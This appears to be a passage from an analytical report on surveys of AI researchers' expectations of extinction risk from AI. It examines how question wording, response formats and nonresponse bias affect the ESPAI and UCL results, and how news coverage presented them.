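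If researchers who expected HLMI sooner were also reliably more worried, the 13-year shift toward earlier forecasts should have brought more worry. But worry did not increase on the extinction questions, and it decreased on the long-run impact question. This is only weak evidence against a strong link between expected timing and worry, because the two could be linked among individuals even if their averages moved separately.

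Researchers have also become somewhat more aware that they disagree, at least about timing. In 2016, AI Impacts found that more than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, although their forecasts varied enormously. In 2023, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". Nobody has asked the equivalent question about extinction.

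### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field between the first two waves, mostly in September and October 2019. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 responded. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, the lowest in any of the four surveys. The medians for the other outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16% and 10%, close to those of 2016.

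The 2019 question was slightly different, which may explain the apparent dip in worry before the rise in 2022. Most respondents got a new definition of HLMI, under which machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a lower bar than ESPAI's, and people may well expect less disruption from less capable machines. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own for this reason.

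A modest difference in opinion, or in the definition, would also be enough to explain why the 2019 median was 2% rather than 5%. A median of 2% means that at least half of respondents answered 2% or less. In 2023, 42% answered less than 5%, so the median would have dropped below 5% if about another 8% of the sample had given lower answers.

The survey included a small group of respondents from 2016, but their answers show little about how individual views on extinction changed. The 373 answers to the long-run impact question come from both the new sample and the returning respondents. The two groups were also given different definitions of HLMI, so comparing them would mix the effect of the definition with any difference in opinion.

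### Are there two peaks?

Grace and colleagues report neither a bimodality coefficient nor a dip test for the ESPAI data, and nobody else appears to have published a formal test for bimodality. Grace invited readers to analyze the public 2022 answers and share the results, but so many answers are round numbers that either test would be hard to interpret.

The published shares show roughly how answers were distributed in 2023. Grace and colleagues also report that one in ten respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 25% or more. The bands below have different widths, so the last column divides each share by the width of its band.

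| Probability of "extremely bad" | Share of respondents | Share per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% | 8.4 |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% | 1.9 |
| 25% or more | 10% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily, as it would for a distribution with a single peak near zero and a long tail. The top band is 75 points wide, so it could still contain a small second peak, perhaps among people who answered 50%. But researchers who put the risk at 25% or more made up at most about a tenth of the sample.

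A second camp could be larger on the extinction questions, where the tail of high answers is heavier. An interquartile range of 19 points would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%, which are both natural answers to give. If those were the quartiles for the first question in 2023, the lower three-quarters of respondents contributed at most 6.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The most worried quarter would then have given extinction an average probability of at least 39%, while half of the sample put it at 5% or less. That is a deep disagreement, even if the distribution has no gap in the middle. It also isn't new, since the same calculation for 2022 gives an average of at least 37% for the most worried quarter.

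### Hope and fear in the same person

A field whose members give a wide range of probabilities may be less divided than it appears if most of them are unsure. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents to the 2023 question about AI's long-run impact considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. Among those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good" ones.

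About a third of all respondents expected AI to turn out well on balance but still saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. They don't fit easily into either camp in the public argument about AI.

However, net optimists were less likely than other respondents to give the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who did so was 48% among net optimists and 58% in the whole sample, which implies about 78% among everyone else.

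The other 52% of net optimists, who make up 35% of all respondents, gave less than 5% to the worst outcome, extinction or something comparable. Some of them may have given a lot of probability to "on balance bad", so not all were confident that things would go well. But the group is large enough that AI Impacts went too far on the optimistic side when it summarized these results by saying that there are "few confident optimists or pessimists".

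Individual respondents' uncertainty has not obviously grown or shrunk. On average, respondents gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 36% in 2016 and 38% in 2022, and Grace and colleagues report that it fell slightly in 2023.

### Arguments and policies

ESPAI's multiple-choice questions about the arguments behind the worry are easier to compare, since AI Impacts has published the full distribution of answers for 2016 and 2022. One question is about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems doing AI research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The share of respondents who chose one of the two extreme answers, that this argument was "quite unlikely" or "quite likely" to be broadly correct, fell from 37% of 232 in 2016 to 27% of 386 in 2022. The drop is about 2.6 times its standard error, so opinion on this argument seems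 to have become less spread out.

The share of respondents who said Stuart Russell's argument points to at least a very important problem, by contrast, rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, and was 54% in 2023. The standard deviation was about 1.1 in both 2016 and 2022, with the five answers scored from 1 to 5, so researchers became more concerned between those years but their answers did not spread apart.

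The standard deviation of answers about how valuable it was to work on the problem now rose from 0.92 to 1.09, the clearest increase in spread in the published ESPAI results. In 2016, 63% of respondents said this work was less valuable than work on other problems in AI, and 8% said it was more valuable. By 2022, the shares were 40% and 27%. Because the earlier answers were clustered near the bottom of the scale, some increase in spread was likely once the average rose. The calculation also treats the five possible answers as equally far apart, which they may not be.

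Support for safety research grew much more than opposition to it. The share of respondents who wanted society to give this research higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The increase from 2016 to 2022 is about four times its standard error, even with only 167 respondents in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The increase from 2022 to 2023 could easily be due to chance. The full distributions from AI Impacts show where the support came from.

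| Priority for AI safety research | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

Answers mostly shifted toward more priority, rather than toward both ends of the scale. The middle answer lost almost half of its share, and the share wanting less or much less priority also fell, from 13% to 11%. The standard deviation on the same five-point scoring was about 1.0 in both years.

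Respondents were more divided over the speed of AI development than over safety research. In 2023 the survey asked for the first time what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Grace and colleagues report that 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Progress that was "much slower" appealed to 5%, and "much faster" to 16%.

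These answers were spread widely but had only one peak. The most common was "somewhat slower", at 30%, and the shares declined with each step from there towards "much faster". About 80% of respondents chose the current speed or one step either side of it. The question was asked in only one wave, so we can't tell whether researchers had been closer together before. The published results also don't show whether those who wanted slower progress were the same people who feared extinction.

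## How much of the division comes from the way questions are worded?

Wording explains much of the apparent contradiction between surveys of AI researchers, but little of the disagreement within ESPAI. Researchers who read the same question about extinction gave widely different probabilities, and rewording it moved the average answer by only a few percentage points. The type of question matters far more between surveys. When ESPAI asked for a probability, about half of respondents gave extinction or a comparable outcome at least a 10% chance. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers for their greatest worry, about 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

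### Three versions of one question

In 2023 each respondent saw one of the three extinction questions, chosen at random. All three concerned the same outcome, extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and differed only in cause and time limit. The figures below come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts, and include the long-run impact question for comparison.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
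|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run impact question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

For the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues describe the shares in one passage as people who answered "greater than" 10%, and elsewhere as people who answered "at least" 10%. "At least" must be right, because the median answer to the loss of control question was exactly 10%. If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

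Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet the question about it had the higher median answer. A person who gave 10% to the narrow question and 5% to the general one would be contradicting themselves, like someone who thought rain tomorrow morning was more likely than rain tomorrow.

Nobody saw both questions, so no respondent is known to have contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups are comparable. If all researchers would have answered both questions consistently, the average across the whole population could not be higher for the narrow question than for the broad one. Either the gap is due to chance, or some researchers would have contradicted themselves if they had seen both.

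Grace noticed the same oddity in 2022 and suggested it might be an accident. That explanation fits the medians well. In 2023, 47% of respondents to one question and 51% to the other answered at least 10%. Chance could explain that difference, but because the shares fell on either side of one half, one median was double the other. Chance explains the means less well. They differed by 3.2 points in 2023 and 4.8 points in 2022. Combining the two years gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, and chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than once in 500 tries.

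Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rate a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. A named cause can make an outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable. The question's grammar may also have led some people to read it as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control AI. A researcher who saw a 20% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance of extinction in that case, should have answered 8% but might have answered 40%.

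The time limit lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it logically should. The drop is small, which suggests that researchers who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within a century.

These effects are small compared with the disagreement among people who saw the same wording. The difference between researchers who saw the general question and those who saw the loss of control question accounts for about 0.4% of the total variance in their answers. The figure would still be below 1% if the 100-year question were included.

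### Why did only one kind of question show less worry in 2023?

The gap is wider between the long-run impact question, where the mean answer in 2023 was 9%, and the extinction questions, where the means were between 14% and 19%. Different samples can't explain this, because nearly everyone who took the survey answered one question of each kind.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Extinction is the survey's own example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so the probability of "extremely bad" should be at least as high as the probability of extinction. A respondent could reconcile the answers by believing that AI well short of HLMI could destroy humanity, or that some forms of disempowerment, such as rule by wise and benevolent machines, would not be extremely bad. But it seems unlikely that enough respondents held such views to explain the whole gap.

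The format is a more likely reason. The long-run impact question has five boxes that must add up to 100%, while each extinction question has only one. Someone with no idea what to answer might start from 20% in each of the five boxes, but from 50% when the only outcomes are extinction and no extinction. If people adjust too little from their starting point, they will give higher answers in the single box.

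But format can't be the full explanation, because the formats were the same in 2022, when the mean for "extremely bad" was 14% and the mean for the general extinction question was 15.7%. The gap opened when the mean for "extremely bad" fell and the mean for extinction did not. In 2023, AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions. About half of the respondents rated 11 possible problems with AI, including misinformation and inequality, before the long-run impact question. This may have drawn their attention away from extinction.

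The fall is probably too large for the ratings to be the main cause. If they alone had lowered the overall mean from 14% to 9%, the half of respondents who gave them would have had to average about 4% while the other half stayed at 14%. AI Impacts chose that half at random, so anyone could test for a smaller effect in the public data. Higher dropout in 2022 is another partial explanation. Until someone separates these effects, the fall in worry on the long-run impact question is weak evidence that researchers' beliefs changed.

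### How large can framing effects be?

The timing questions produced much larger effects. Some respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, and others estimated when labor would be fully automated. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, and full automation requires machines that can do every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

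Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, about 70 years later. The gap was more than 60 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The HLMI forecast moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and this smaller difference attracted much more attention.

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" may not explain the whole gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the difference.

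Changing the question format had a large effect even when the subject stayed the same. In 2023, people who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the combined answers of people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that AI Impacts also has to use judgment when it fits a curve to each person's answers and when it combines the curves. The extinction questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single percentage.

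Some wording changes have no visible effect. In 2023, half of the people who answered the question about prioritizing safety research saw an extra example of that research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave almost identical answers, even though the extra example could have made safety research sound more practical and less concerned with distant catastrophes.

Nobody has tested the extinction questions on AI researchers in a radically different format. Grace and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million. An effect of that size would turn an estimate of 5% into about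 1 in 20 million.

Grace responded to this criticism in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and would be even less likely to type 10% or 50%. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has been observed only once. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably met other examples of unlikely events, gave a higher median on the extinction questions (9%) than those who had thought about it little (5%).

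This is a good defense of the median, but it leaves the lowest answers in doubt. Grace accepts that many people who answered 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. On the log-odds scale, one in a million is twice as far from 1% as 1% is from 50%. Some of the field's largest disagreements could therefore be among people who all gave answers close to zero, and the survey would not show them.

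### The greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader population than ESPAI did. The UCL team listed 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers did not have to pass review at a leading conference, and some were by social scientists who study AI. The team invited 99,516 people from this list, chosen at random, to a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses.

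One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. Only 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them.

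O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in work on AI safety. It does correct the impression that extinction is most researchers' main concern, but it doesn't conflict with a median probability of 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name convincing fake news as their greatest worry, because they think its spread is almost certain and it is already happening. If every researcher reasoned this way, the ESPAI median would be 5% and nobody in the UCL survey would name existential risk.

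Someone else with the same 5% might name extinction because it would be so much worse. The UCL question doesn't specify whether to consider a harm's likelihood, severity or timing, so two researchers with identical expectations could end up in different categories. Respondents can also name only one worry, so the results don't distinguish someone who ranks extinction second from someone who thinks the idea is absurd.

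ESPAI's results show that both findings can be true of the same people. About half of the 2023 respondents rated 11 problems. The spread of false information came first, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ordered the problems from most to least extreme concern. ESPAI's respondents thus had priorities similar to those of the UCL respondents, although nearly half of ESPAI's respondents also gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

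The 3.4% also depends on where the team drew the line between categories. Four others cover closely related fears:

| UCL category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Total, if no answer is in two categories | 12.0% |

The total is an upper limit because one answer could count in several categories, and the shares across all 51 categories add up to well over 100%. Each answer had at most three categories, so the true share for these five together is between 4% and 12%. Many of these answers may have had nothing to do with extinction. The team's example for "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", while its example for "disempowerment" was much closer to ESPAI's wording. But some people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered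 pandemics.

Karanam, the team member who did most of this sorting, is more cautious about the 3% figure than the paper is. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam notes that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about alignment and control.

Differences between the questions also explain why respondents look much more pessimistic in ESPAI than in the UCL survey. Only 9% of UCL respondents thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and 87% thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. In ESPAI, 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 32% did not. The UCL question was about AI in general and offered "balanced" as an answer, while ESPAI's was about the long-run effect of machines that surpass people at everything.

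### Beliefs about AGI

The UCL survey also offers some evidence about constraint, the link between a person's answers to different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, but did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

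About 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable gave existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. One would expect these differences if researchers fell into two camps, one worried about what AI will become and the other about exaggerated claims.

But we can infer little about most of the field from this link. About 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named a worry other than catastrophe, and 90% of those who disagreed named a worry other than hype. Those who expected AGI were also much more likely than others to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. If belief in AGI goes with both more fear of catastrophe and more enthusiasm for speed, it doesn't neatly divide researchers into the worried and the unworried.

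### Does ESPAI assume what it sets out to measure?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read ESPAI's questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He told Scientific American ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Among other things, he objected that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

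Because of the assumption, someone who doubts that HLMI will ever be built, but thinks it would probably be a disaster, can look as worried in a chart of the answers as someone who expects both HLMI and disaster.

However, the extinction questions contain no such assumption, and in both 2022 and 2023 their means were higher than the mean for "extremely bad". If the assumption had been the main source of worry, the means for the extinction questions should have been lower. This test is imperfect because the extinction questions came at the end of the survey, after respondents had spent time thinking about HLMI.

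Dietterich also objected that the survey concentrated on how much to worry, when it would be useful to analyze each risk carefully instead. Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She later pointed out in the AI Impacts FAQ that half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction.

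### Extinction by what means?

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and left unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist.

The loss of control question specifies a mechanism, though only in broad terms, and it produced the highest estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered the numbers. But van Erven's complaint points to a real problem in measuring disagreement, because a vague question can make people who agree look divided.

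Suppose two researchers each see a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 20% chance that people end up comfortable but powerless in a world that AI systems run. One counts the second outcome as "severe disempowerment" and answers 22%. The other does not and answers 2%, although both have the same expectations about the future.

Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's most serious limitations. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the questions don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some people mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. She says the wording was deliberately broad because AI Impacts wanted to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. The organization also tested questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought each one meant. Such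 testing can catch confusing phrases, but it can't ensure that thousands of people will interpret "disempowerment" the same way.

It is unknown how much of the spread comes from differences in how respondents interpret the question. Researchers could test this by asking one random group about literal extinction and another about disempowerment without extinction. If the answers within each group were much closer together than ESPAI's, a good part of the apparent disagreement would be about the meaning of words.

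### Are the numbers real beliefs?

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters with special access to the truth. In their view, asking for probabilities sheds "very little light on diversity or uncertainty" and leaves no room for people to describe risk in their own terms. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls a probability of extinction "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to learn from, and averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

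A related objection is that many researchers had no probability in mind before they opened the survey. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that researchers show much less concern in public than one would expect if half of them saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A reader raised the objection in a comment on the essay, arguing that researchers will put a number in a box, but the number may mean very little to them.

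The 2022 ESPAI questionnaire from AI Impacts warned that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked for "current best guesses". But the survey also pushes people towards giving a number. In 2023, respondents could skip every question except the one about long-run impact.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that guesses can be informative even when they are poor forecasts. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. She also argues that guesses are unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology is already betting on some view of its dangers. She would rather hear from many fairly well-informed people than rely on the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

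This is a reason to ask the question, but it doesn't establish what the spread of answers means. If people invent their numbers on the spot, some of the spread is noise, and the same researcher might write 5% on Monday and 15% on Friday. If half of the variance in answers to the general extinction question were noise, the standard deviation of researchers' settled views would be about 16 points instead of 23. Asking the same people twice, a few weeks apart, would show how large the noise is. Noise is less of a problem for trends because, if it stays about the same from one wave to the next, it makes the field look more divided in every wave but doesn't create a rise or fall in division.

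The complaint that ESPAI conceals diversity is less convincing. Its answers include 0%, 50% and everything in between, and about two-thirds of respondents put some probability on both the best and the worst outcomes. The diversity disappears when someone reduces those answers to a median. The UCL question also loses information, because it records what each person fears most but not how likely or serious they think it is.

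### The sponsor's interest

Critics have also objected to AI Impacts, the organization that runs ESPAI. Scientific American reported that it had received money from several organizations that promote effective altruism, and that some researchers suspected the movement of influencing the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, said that some people in the field felt the focus on existential risk came at the expense of other issues. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

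Grace told Scientific American that she could do little about the objection that she and her colleagues are effective altruists. She said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that beliefs at AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think". In the AI Impacts FAQ, she writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money pays respondents, to encourage people without strong opinions to take part. She writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to satisfy the donors.

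When IT Brew asked her whether the 5% figure was good or bad news, she answered, "I think it's totally bad news" (*What's so scary about AI besides human extinction*, 2024).

Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone tampered with the answers. A sponsor's interests are more likely to influence which subjects a survey covers and which results its organizers publicize. The same applies to the UCL team, who argue in their paper that work on AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones. A constant slant has a limited effect on measurements of polarization over time. The long-run impact question was worded the same way in all three waves, so if the wording inflates worry, it probably did so in both 2016 and 2023.

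### From answers to headlines

Most people know these surveys only through news reports. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the 2023 median as the whole field's finding. Its opening sentence gave 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combines two questions and leaves out disempowerment. The median was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* was closer to the data, but a "chance" could be anything from 1% to 99%.

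The UCL results gave the opposite impression. Karanam's article on whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI is subtitled "Our survey suggests not", but the survey found only that few of them put it first.

The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of question. The figures in this table are all accurate, and all but the last come from the 2023 ESPAI.

| What respondents did | Share |
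|---|---|
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 5% | 58% |
| Gave extinction through loss of control at least 10% | 51% |
| Gave extinction from AI advances at least 10% | 47% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 38% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 25% | 10% |
| Named existential risk as their greatest worry (UCL, 2024) | 3.4% |

A journalist could use the first row to report that most researchers see a serious danger, the second or third to report that experts are evenly split, and either of the last two to report that few are worried. The report of a split would be the most misleading, because any set of answers divides roughly in half at its median, however close together the answers are. If half of a field answered 9% and the other half 10%, exactly 50% would have answered at least 10%, and a journalist could report an even split among people who almost completely agreed.

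Headlines that divide researchers into optimists and pessimists also leave out those who are both. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues that grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41%, saw high risks and high benefits.

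## Could the people who did not answer change the picture?

More than three-quarters of the researchers invited to each ESPAI wave did not respond. AI Impacts has good evidence that a small, committed group of worried researchers did not produce the median of 5%. The evidence about trends is much weaker. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell by 10 points between 2022 and 2023, and a modest change in who responded could account for the whole fall.

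### Response rates

The 2016 figures below come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, and the UCL figures from O'Donovan and colleagues. The others come from AI Impacts and the later paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Invited | Responded | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | Not reported |
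| ESPAI 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 536 (13%) |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2,650 (14%) |
| UCL 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 (7.6%) | 5,318 (5%) |

The UCL response rate includes everyone who started the survey. Calculated the same way, the rate for ESPAI 2023 would be 18%, because another 492 people opened that survey but answered no questions.

Grace and colleagues consider 15% typical for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but which predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A typical rate can still produce a biased result, and a large sample doesn't prevent this. The bias in a percentage is

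bias = (1 − response rate) × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents)

Suppose that 38% of respondents give the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, but only 28% of non-respondents would. With a 15% response rate, the bias is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points, and the true share is 29.5%. The usual margin of error for 2,704 answers is about 2 points, so the range around 38% would not include the true share. Inviting ten times as many people with the same response patterns would shrink the margin to 0.6 points but leave the bias at 8.5 points.

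### A neutral invitation

The 2023 invitation did not mention extinction, but it named some of the organizers and linked to earlier surveys. Researchers who recognized AI Impacts could have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction.

Katja Grace tested this informally in 2022 by sending invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts. She reports in the AI Impacts FAQ that each logo got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, so it's unlikely that any of them attracted many extra respondents. But similar rates don't show that the same kinds of people responded to each logo, because one that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten skeptics would leave the rate unchanged. Grace also says it was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation too.

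She thinks people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. A few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Other researchers decline because they dislike the survey, as Thomas Dietterich did.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and two of them cited the likely effects of such research among their reasons. One mentioned advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace doubts that even 10% of non-respondents decline for reasons like these.

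If 10% of non-respondents did, all of them put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled respondents, the 2023 share who put the risk at 10% or more would fall only from 38% to about 35%. But a result of two people out of 12 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 2% to 48%.

### Payments and reminders

AI Impacts' 2023 payment experiment could have shown whether payment changes who responds, as well as how many. If unpaid respondents were much more worried than those paid $50, concern about AI was probably one reason the unpaid group took part.

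Grace and colleagues don't report whether the two groups gave different answers. The comparison would be weak anyway. With about 1,000 people in each group, even 150 answers from each would be enough to detect only a gap of about 11 percentage points or more in the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Also, the organizers later offered the unpaid group money, so only answers from the first few days would be usable.

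Survey researchers often treat people who respond only after several reminders as a rough guide to those who never respond. Grace and colleagues sent at least four reminders for the 2023 ESPAI, but they don't compare early and late respondents. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace suggests a stronger test, paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the results change.

### Differences between groups

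For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

A similar check in 2016 found that respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, although neither is likely to be due to chance.

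These imbalances probably had little effect on the totals. In 2023, 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Suppose a quarter of non-respondents worked in industry, which would mean that about 15% of respondents did. Even if industry and academia differed by 10 points, correcting the balance would move the total by less than 1 point. Better representation of Asia might raise the estimates, since respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

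But a group can respond at an average rate even if its worried members respond more often than the rest. Suppose half of a group of 200 academics are worried. If 20 of the worried and 10 of the unworried respond, the response rate is 15%, the same as for ESPAI as a whole. Yet two-thirds of the respondents are worried, and comparing academics with other groups would not reveal the problem. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they could not rule out bias from characteristics they had not measured.

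A question about previous interest is a more relevant measure. Grace and colleagues found that 10.3% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, about 31% of the remaining respondents must have as well.

Grace stresses in the AI Impacts FAQ that the median on the extinction questions was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject. This is AI Impacts' best evidence, and it shows that the median did not depend on committed worriers. It is less useful for studying polarization, because a median doesn't measure the size of an alarmed minority. It also can't show whether people who had thought little about the subject were more willing to respond if it made them uneasy.

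### People who left early

Some people might have quit when they saw questions about catastrophe. In 2023 this can't have mattered much, because 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace works out a worst case for the extinction questions. If the least worried 5% had quit and another 5% had skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a probability of 5%.

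The 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing create more uncertainty. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them and the few respondents who never answered the long-run impact question would have given the worst outcome less than a 10% chance, the 2023 share giving it at least 10% would be 31% instead of 38%.

People leaving the survey early is a bigger problem for the 2022 wave, in which 179 of the 738 respondents did not answer the long-run impact question. If all of them had answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more in 2022 would drop from 48% to 36%. The same assumption lowers the 2023 share only to 37%, so the fall between the two waves would disappear. That assumption is extreme, and if the people who left were instead 20 points less likely than the others to answer 10% or more, the 2022 share would be 43% and about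 half of the fall would remain.

### The widest possible bounds

We can infer very little from the surveys about all the researchers invited unless we assume something about those who did not answer. The table shows the published results for the long-run impact question, converted to numbers per 1,000 people invited.

| Per 1,000 researchers invited | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 63 | 56 |
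| Gave "extremely bad" less than 10% | 68 | 91 |
| Did not answer the question | 869 | 853 |

The true share in 2023 could have been as low as 6%, if everyone who did not answer would have given less than 10%, or as high as 91%, if they would all have given at least 10%. For 2022, the range is 6% to 93%. For the UCL survey, the same calculation puts the share of researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk between 0.1% and 96%.

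The width of these ranges depends only on the proportion of people who did not answer. A survey that got answers from 600 of 1,000 researchers would give a range 40 points wide. That is less than half the width of ESPAI's range, even though ESPAI got 2,704 answers.

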